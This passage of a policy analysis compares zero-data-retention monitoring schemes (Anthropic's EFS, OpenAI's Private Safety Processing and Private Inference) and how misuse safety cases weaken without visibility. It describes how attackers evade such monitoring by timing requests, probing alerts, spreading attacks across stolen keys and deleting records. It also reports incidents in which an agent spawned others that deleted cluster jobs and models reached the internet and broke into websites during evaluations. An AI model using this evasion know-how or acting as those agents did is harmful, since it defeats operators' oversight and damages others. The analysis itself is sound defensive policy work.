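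The EFS alert record lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or answers. The bank can fetch the record from its storage or through an API, and feed it into the software that collects its other security alerts. According to Abdullahi, the bank's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

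If Exame is right that staff cannot read the sealed records, the team needs another copy of the text. It would presumably use the identifiers to find the conversation in the bank's own logs, but those would not include requests a thief sent with a stolen API key. The bank could cancel the key but might not find out what the thief had asked. This gap matters less if Anthropic can unseal a record after an incident.

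In September, Anthropic wrote that flags would go directly to the customer. In November, Jon Turow, its head of safeguards for its most advanced models, said that Anthropic would also get an alert but could not open the related data, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Abdullahi calls the information Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata". Neither Metz nor Abdullahi lists the metadata fields, so it is unclear whether Anthropic sees the type of harm or only that an alert exists.

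The beta covers Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, and customers can store their data with Amazon or Google. Anthropic plans to add Microsoft Foundry. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving data, and for managing keys. Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud services.

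On Anthropic's own API, EFS covers only ordinary requests and answers. The batch service does not accept new jobs, and Anthropic's hosted agent service does not run. Other features that store data, such as the code execution tool, remain available, but EFS does not cover them, and neither does Legacy ZDR.

### How often EFS scans the data

Press accounts of the scan schedule differ. Metz reports that Anthropic's software will do "occasional 15-minute scans", while others describe a scan every 15 minutes. Anthropic's September announcement mentions only a rolling window of traffic. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic had not said how long the window is, which an attacker planning to space out requests would want to know.

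Turow may have meant that each scan takes 15 minutes, or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. A scan of only 15 minutes of traffic could find a burst of jailbreak attempts but would miss the slow campaigns that led Anthropic to require 30 days of data, so at least some of the scans probably look further back.

A scan every 15 minutes is possible, but each one is unlikely to reread the full 30 days of records. Suppose a firm stores 50 gigabytes a month and its cloud provider charges a typical list price of 9 cents for each gigabyte that leaves its network. If the software ran outside that network, reading everything once would cost about $4.50. Reading it every 15 minutes for 30 days, or 2,880 times, would cost about $13,000, a material expense for most customers. The software could avoid this by reading only the new records and combining them with scores or summaries from earlier ones.

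Turow's description, as Metz reports it, is the better evidence for now, and it does not support a fixed 15-minute interval. The schedule matters most for fast attacks. If the software scanned every 15 minutes, the bank could learn of a stolen key in time to limit the damage, but with daily scans a thief might copy a database and leave before the first alert.

### ZDR while customers waited for EFS

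EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under ZDR in the meantime. It later added Fable 5.2, but the published offer did not include any Mythos model. Customers could use the arrangement for internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude could also extend it to their eligible customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

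Under the arrangement, Anthropic no longer stored the text, so it could not search it later or have people review it. Anthropic kept its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems running and could withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse. If it also kept classifier results, as it does under ordinary ZDR, it could still count the flags on an account.

Limiting the offer to internal applications was sensible because it mostly kept out members of the public, who might type anything into a chatbot. But it did nothing about stolen logins, one of Anthropic's main reasons for wanting to monitor businesses. A firm that used the arrangement from September to the end of December would have gone four months without cross-request monitoring, which was the reason Anthropic had introduced its storage rule in June.

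AWS set 31 December 2026 as the end date on Bedrock, after which it planned to store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. The EFS beta had opened 38 days before that date. A bank that could not approve and install EFS in time would have to let AWS store its text or stop using Fable, unless AWS moved the date.

### Private Inference

Under EFS and ZDR, the developer's servers still read each prompt to answer it. By late November OpenAI was running an early (alpha) test of Private Inference, a system meant to change this. Metz reports that with Private Inference, OpenAI could not see prompts or answers even while its technology processed them.

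OpenAI has published little about the design. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses the technologies the design would probably need, including confidential computing and remote attestation.

Confidential computing, which Google uses to protect Gemini on a customer's server, relies on a processor that keeps part of its memory encrypted and closed to everything outside. Here it would protect the customer's text on a server that OpenAI controls. But the customer needs a way to check that OpenAI is using such a processor and that the software inside is what OpenAI claims.

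Remote attestation provides that check. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software, a short code that changes if the software changes. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The customer's program checks the signature, then compares the hash with the one for the approved software. If they match, the program encrypts the prompt so that only the closed part of that machine can read it. The model runs there, and the machine encrypts the answer before sending it out.

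Safety checks would also have to run in the closed area, because OpenAI's other systems could not read the text. They could also run on the customer's computers, but a dishonest customer might switch them off. A classifier in the closed area could block a dangerous answer immediately. To compare requests over time, the software would also need access to earlier ones, perhaps by encrypting them, storing them elsewhere and loading them back. It could then send OpenAI a category and severity, as in Private Safety Processing. OpenAI has not made clear whether it will combine the two systems in this way.

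Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is trustworthy. If OpenAI wrote the program and published the hash, the customer still relies on OpenAI unless someone independent has examined the code. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from processors of this kind, often by physically tampering with the machine, and whoever runs OpenAI's data centres has physical access to the machines.

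Private Inference would still give customers a stronger guarantee than a promise that staff will not read their prompts. Under an ordinary system, an employee might only need to change some software or an access rule to read them. With attestation, changing the software would change its hash, and the customer's program would not send the prompt.

| System | Who holds the text | Who holds the keys | Who runs the detection software | Who receives alerts |
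|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | The customer | The customer, presumably | OpenAI, though where it runs is not public | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | OpenAI, in encrypted form | The customer | OpenAI, though where it runs is not public | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
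| EFS on Anthropic's API | The customer | The customer | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without the text |
| EFS on Bedrock or Google-managed Claude | The customer | The customer | The cloud company | The customer; details for Anthropic are unclear |
| Private Inference | Not public | Not public | Presumably OpenAI's software in closed hardware | Not public |

### Dishonest customers and attacks across companies

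EFS and Private Safety Processing should work well against a rogue employee at an honest company. The company's security team receives the alert, knows who the employee is, and can ask the employee's manager whether the work was authorised. The team has good reason to act because the employee may be endangering the company.

If the company is the attacker, the alert goes to the people responsible. They can ignore the alert or invent an innocent explanation. They can also learn from the alerts what the software detects, and change their method until the alerts stop. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives, and Anthropic can ask the customer about an alert. But both would have to decide without reading the text, and would find it hard to contradict a firm that claimed to be running an authorised security test. Careful vetting is therefore important for all three systems,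 because it can keep such a company from getting access.

Attacks that use several companies' accounts are also hard to detect, because each company stores only its own records. In the earlier example of 100 mildly suspicious requests, adding up all the scores caught 97% of attackers. If an attacker instead uses API keys stolen from five banks and sends 20 requests through each, software that examines each bank separately has about a 20% chance of detecting the attack at any one bank (1 − Φ(3.09 − 0.5√20) ≈ 0.20). The chance that at least one bank gets an alert is about 67%. Even these figures assume that the software can distinguish the thief's requests from those of the bank's employees.

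A developer could improve the odds by combining scores from all five banks without seeing any text. It still receives the requests, so it could also check whether the same internet address was using several companies' keys. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that led it to build Private Safety Processing, but does not say whether the system compares different customers. A bank might reasonably object if software read its text alongside a competitor's, but would have less reason to object to a comparison of scores.

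### Missing records and unanswered alerts

A customer that controls the storage, or an intruder who has taken over the customer's cloud account, may be able to delete the evidence. Encryption should make it hard to alter an EFS record unnoticed, assuming Anthropic uses a standard form that detects changes, but it cannot prevent deletion. If someone deletes a record before the next scan, the software may never read it.

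The provider can check for missing records without seeing any text. It knows how many requests it answered, so it could compare that number with the number of stored records and stop serving a customer whose records were missing. Cloud companies also offer storage that prevents even an administrator from deleting a file for a set period. It is unclear whether EFS or Private Safety Processing requires either protection.

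When the provider stores the encrypted text, the customer can hide it in a cruder way, by disabling or deleting the encryption key. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt such data within about an hour after a customer disables its key, and cannot recover the data if someone deletes the key. But this would make all of the data under that key unreadable, and Anthropic would presumably notice.

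Customers may also ignore alerts. Help Net Security observed that the security team at a regulated firm would now have to staff the alert queue. Suppose 50,000 people at a large bank use the model, and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them each month. If each of the 50 false alarms takes half an hour to check, the bank needs 25 hours of staff time a month, which it can easily provide. A small company might have nobody to read an alert that arrives on a Friday evening.

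Anthropic's September announcement sets no deadline for customers to respond to an alert. Anthropic also receives an alert, so it could suspend a customer that repeatedly failed to respond, but this would punish an understaffed hospital just as it would a criminal. A better rule might let Anthropic block only the affected API key until someone at the customer had looked at the alert.

### False alarms, appeals and updates

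Customers can probably resolve many false alarms better than the developer can. A penetration tester's employer has the contract that authorises the test, and a law firm knows that it is defending an accused hacker, whereas Anthropic's reviewers would have had to guess or ask.

The developer loses a way to learn from its mistakes. Anthropic cannot read the flagged text under EFS and promises not to train its classifiers on it, so it depends on customers' reports to find out which alerts were false. It learns even less about the attacks its software missed. It can still test new methods on simulated attacks and on traffic that other customers let it keep, but a bank's traffic may be quite different.

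False alarms do more harm to the customer if the developer can act on them alone. OpenAI can restrict an account based on an alarm's category and severity, and a customer that wants to appeal can choose what information to share. A customer that may not disclose the text, for example because it is legally privileged, would have to appeal without the best evidence. Anthropic's announcement says that the customer's staff handle flags but does not describe an appeals process for EFS.

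How quickly a developer can update the detection software depends on who runs it. Anthropic can presumably change the version on its own API within hours, but AWS controls the version on Bedrock. A new version could search the past 30 days of records for a newly discovered jailbreak, which is impossible under Legacy ZDR.

With Private Inference, every update would change the hash. If customers had to approve each new version, a bank might take weeks to accept an urgent fix. If their programs accepted any version that OpenAI signed, OpenAI could release a version that leaked prompts. OpenAI could publish every version in a permanent public log, so customers could accept updates immediately and experts could inspect them afterwards. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges for these designs.

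### Whether 30 days of storage is "zero" retention

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should ask where the company stores it, for how long, and what it does with it. Under EFS, the data is stored in the customer's cloud account for 30 days and used for automated searches. "Zero data retention" therefore accurately describes only what the provider keeps. Anthropic makes this fairly clear in its documentation, where "not stored" under EFS means "not stored by Anthropic".

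The difference matters to a customer that wanted no record to exist. Under Legacy ZDR, a law firm could choose to keep no log, so a thief or a court would find nothing at either company. Under EFS, the firm has to keep 30 days of records. A court could order it to preserve them, although the firm might be unable to read them. Most large companies already keep their own logs, so for them EFS adds less risk than storage at Anthropic would.

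It is also unclear whether Anthropic can keep flagged text under EFS. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the text has reached the customer's storage. But Anthropic's API documentation still allows it to keep flagged sessions for up to two years under any ZDR arrangement, with no exception for EFS. Anthropic may have meant this only for its other arrangements, but a customer should settle the point in its contract, since flagged conversations are often the ones it most wants to keep private.

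### What customers and outsiders can verify

No independent test of how well any of these systems detects misuse seems to be public, and neither company has published a detection rate or false-alarm rate for them. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS during private testing, and Anthropic has quoted many customers who praise it. These statements are good evidence that large companies find the storage terms acceptable, but poor evidence about detection, because a customer that receives no alerts cannot tell whether its traffic was clean or the software missed something.

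| Claim | What a customer can check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| EFS records are in the customer's storage | The customer can see the files and who opened them | That Anthropic deleted its temporary copies |
| The customer controls the keys | The cloud's key service can log each use, and the customer can disable a key | What the software does with the text after decrypting it |
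| The developer's staff cannot read the text | Little | Nearly all of it |
| OpenAI receives only category and severity | The customer sees its own alert | That nothing else reaches OpenAI |
| The software finds misuse across requests | Whether it catches a simulated attack | Its performance on real attacks |
| Private Inference hides text from OpenAI | The hash, if OpenAI offers attestation | That the approved software is safe |

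Simulated attacks would be the easiest place to start. With Anthropic's permission, a bank could ask its security testers to spread a harmless imitation of a data theft across several accounts and weeks, then record whether an alert arrived and how long it took. If 20 banks each ran five such tests, they could publish the combined results of 100 trials without revealing any customer's text. If the software detected 80 of the 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from roughly 71% to 87%, although this estimate would be useful only if the simulated attacks resembled real ones.

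## What a safety argument can claim when the developer cannot see use

A developer that knew how often its monitoring caught simulated attacks could use that figure in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British defence ministry's definition of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The environment matters because a model that is safe on the developer's monitored API may not be safe on a server the developer cannot see.

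### How a developer argues that misuse is unlikely

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which a model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that the model, with its safeguards, adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

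The developer first argues that the model could do this much harm only by helping novices do one particular thing, such as make a pathogen. It then argues that its safeguards keep that risk below the limit and will stay in place for as long as people use the model.

To measure the safeguards, the developer gives testers a set of harmful requests chosen by experts and pays the testers well for getting useful answers. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had got answered by a given time.

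The developer then estimates how many real attackers would put in that much work. The calculation is:

Expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer does this calculation for a world without the model and for a world with it, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

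Safeguards reduce harm by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days for the same chance of success. Someone willing to spend only a month would give up or run out of time.

Some of those 40 days may come from account bans. In the hypothetical case, classifiers block harmful requests and log each incident. The developer suspends users who keep making suspicious requests, then warns them, and finally bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the authorities.

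Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately, because banning testers would interrupt their search for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If each new account took five days and the attacker needed six, bans would account for 30 of the 40 extra days. Without bans, the whole attack would take 30 days, so the attacker with a month could finish it.

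Testing continues after release, and testers also look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs to such a model are highly uncertain and that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose cautious values.

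### Which claims fail without visibility

Most of the evidence in this safety case comes from testers, not customers' traffic, so zero data retention weakens the case less than one might expect. Several claims still need changes, and private hosting weakens the case more.

| Claim | ZDR on the developer's API | Model on the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards in use are at least as strong as those tested | Fails if the test included monitoring that ZDR customers do not have | Fails if the customer can loosen the filters |
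| Bans cost attackers as much time as the developer estimated | Weaker, because the developer has only classifier results to go on | Fails unless the customer finds and suspends the attacker |
| The developer can correct a problem within a month | Mostly holds, if the developer learns of the problem | Fails if the developer cannot update or withdraw the model |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Holds | Depends on the customer |
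| Testers are at least as capable as attackers | Unchanged | May fail if the users include well-funded experts |

The difference between an API and an air-gapped system is clearest in the claim that safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this claim by arguing that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove them. That is reasonable for an API, but untrue of an air-gapped system whose owner may turn off the filters. The developer could still argue that the owner is trustworthy, but it would need evidence about the owner, which tests of the model cannot provide.

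The method also suits biology better than hacking. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. An experienced hacker might need the model for only an afternoon, so a response that takes a month would come far too late. Hacking can also do harm in many more ways, which makes it harder to choose test requests that represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the tasks that are easiest or closest to innocent work, reasoning that attackers who cannot get help with those probably cannot get help with the rest.

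### When nobody reports an incident

A developer may also point out that it has seen no serious misuse. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the developer was to see such misuse if it had occurred.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is using its model for a serious attack. If its monitoring would find such an attack 80% of the time, a year without a finding should lower its estimate to about 5% (0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05). If the developer cannot see the traffic and would hear about an attack only 5% of the time, a year without hearing of one should lower the estimate only to about 19%.

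Anthropic's September threat report describes only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos, which was distillation (collecting a model's answers to train another model). This is fairly good evidence of little misuse during the weeks that summer when Anthropic or a cloud company was storing the traffic. A similar result for customers who have used Fable under ZDR since September would be much weaker evidence.

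Anthropic has also found that an absence of alerts can be misleading. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off biology classifiers for Anthropic's contractors also turned off the logging of flags, so for eleven months no flags arrived from the platforms they used, regardless of what they typed. Anthropic could investigate afterwards only because it had kept transcripts, which it could not have done under ZDR. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from authorised attack testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

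In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged started an agent on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started others, one of which deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no record.

Stored records also help little until someone examines them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old records.

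### Attackers who choose their route

An example with invented numbers shows how much unmonitored access could matter. Suppose 100 people seriously attempt misuse in a year. Request-level safeguards fail against 5% of them, and cross-request monitoring stops 80% of the attempts that get through. Monitoring all traffic would then reduce the number of successful attempts from five to one.

| Attempts using unmonitored access | Successes with monitoring | Successes without monitoring | Total |
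|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Attackers choose their route, so the share of attackers who are unmonitored can be much larger than the share of traffic that is. If 5% of the developer's traffic and 5% of attackers are unmonitored, offering ZDR adds only 0.2 successes a year. But if half of the attackers learn that they are less likely to be caught with a ZDR account, and manage to get one, three will succeed. Those 50 people would barely change the share of traffic that is unmonitored, so the developer could not detect the danger from that figure.

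To keep the total at one without any monitoring, the developer would need request-level safeguards that failed only 1% of the time. The same standard applies even if only a few attackers use the unmonitored route, because each monitored attempt has a 1% chance of success (5% × 20%) and the total will rise if unmonitored attempts have a higher chance.

Showing that safeguards are this good takes a lot of testing. If testers' attempts were independent and the safeguards stopped every one, the developer would need about 60 attempts to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%, and about 300 to be 95% confident that it was below 1%. If each attempt took a tester two weeks, 60 attempts would take one person a little over two years, and 300 would take about 12 years.

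The example depends heavily on assuming that monitoring stops 80% of the failures. If it stopped only 20%, four attempts would succeed with full monitoring instead of five without monitoring, and restricting ZDR would hardly justify the burden on customers.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use is a reason for caution about the 80% figure. According to thezvi, a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. This system looks for misbehaving models, so the share of genuine alarms lost could be quite different in a search for criminals among customers.

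### Substitutes for watching customers

A developer can run its tests against the least monitored option that an attacker could realistically get. For zero data retention (ZDR), its estimate of how long an attack would take should leave out any delay from bans that depend on stored text. If some customers are allowed to loosen the filters, testers should have the loosened filters, and if a customer will hold the weights, testers should be free to remove the safeguards altogether. The developer could fairly add the time an attacker would need to get approved for ZDR or steal a login. If the risk is still below the limit, the developer has a good argument for offering every option it tested.

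Test results depend on the skill of the testers. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's August report, the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. A developer that relied only on its own team might overestimate its safeguards.

A developer that cannot see use can still argue that its model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an inability safety case. This argument does not depend on filters or monitoring, so the developer does not need to test them, and it applies even to a model on an air-gapped server. Anthropic seems to have used similar reasoning when it exempted Opus 5 from its retention rule, since the model did so badly at exploiting software flaws. The argument is weaker if a customer can fine-tune the model or give it better tools, because doing so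 may bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed. Developers also cannot make this argument for the most capable models, which are the ones they most want to monitor.

Customer vetting, including the trusted access programmes for cyber work, reduces the number of attackers who can reach the unmonitored route. In the example, each attacker who moves there adds 0.04 expected successes, so a developer that would accept a total of 1.4 expected successes could let through at most 10 of the 100 attackers. Anyone who uses a stolen login counts towards the 10.

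A developer can't easily count the attackers it has let through, because it can't see what they do. It could instead pay testers to apply for access under false identities, much as Clymer and colleagues' second team tries to get past identity checks. If 20 of 100 such applications succeeded, the developer would know its vetting was too weak for this purpose.

Audits of customer-held logs can supply some of the missing evidence about real use. Suppose an attack takes 50 sessions and an auditor reads a random 1% of the customer's sessions. The chance that the auditor reads at least one of the attacker's sessions is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39), and that session may look harmless. With a 0.2% sample, the chance falls to about 10%. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic was sampling 0.2% of the internal traffic in which its recent hacking incidents occurred.

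It would be better for software to scan all the records, as EFS and Private Safety Processing are meant to do, and for the auditor to check how well the software worked. An audit every few months would come too late to stop most attacks, but it could replace a guess such as the 80% in the example with a measurement. The auditor would need complete logs, and it is hard to establish that logs from an air-gapped network are complete, because the developer has no request count of its own to compare with the customer's.

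### Retention in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risks from its models were low. The company called its retention rule essential, but the formal argument seems to rely little on it. According to ai.rud.is, hacking, which is much of the reason for retention, is not one of the report's four threat models and has no risk rating of its own.

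Biological weapons do have a rating. In thezvi's account, Anthropic's argument about them mostly repeats its earlier one about classifiers and universal jailbreaks. A later section lists the retention policy among the benefits of Anthropic being at the frontier of AI development. Neither reviewer describes an estimate of how much the risk would rise if more customers had ZDR. Anthropic apparently treats retention as an extra protection whose effect it has not measured, at least publicly.

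thezvi doubts Anthropic's assumption that someone making a biological weapon would need help over weeks, because an attacker might be stuck on only one problem, and a single answer could then be enough. Linking requests would do little against such a person. Safety would depend on blocking that one answer, and ZDR would make less difference than Anthropic thinks.

Neither reviewer mentions a general test in the report, beyond the retention rule, for when an unmonitored deployment is acceptable. Such a test would be useful for classified networks, where Anthropic says it has no visibility.

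Outsiders also have limited means of checking the argument. GovAI observes that risk reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it did not. In September, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested about its cybersecurity incidents (Casar 2026).

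### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply by other means, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

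Developers that sign the code agree to post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model's abilities and effects after release to judge whether the risk is still acceptable. The code's examples include user feedback, incident reports, bug bounties, searches of public forums, and logging that protects users' privacy. Because these are only examples, a developer could probably satisfy this part of the code without storing any customer's text.

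The code also suggests staged access. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, gives the example of a developer that starts with API access for registered users and opens the model to more people after monitoring has gone well. Staging makes sense if the developer learns something from the early users. If most of them have ZDR, a first stage with no observed problems is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

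The code has no separate rule for ZDR or private deployment, but it says a developer's safeguards should suit how the developer distributes the model. The developer must also explain to regulators why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation invalid. If the explanation relies on monitoring, one such condition is attackers moving to unmonitored access, and a regulator could reasonably ask how large a shift would invalidate it.
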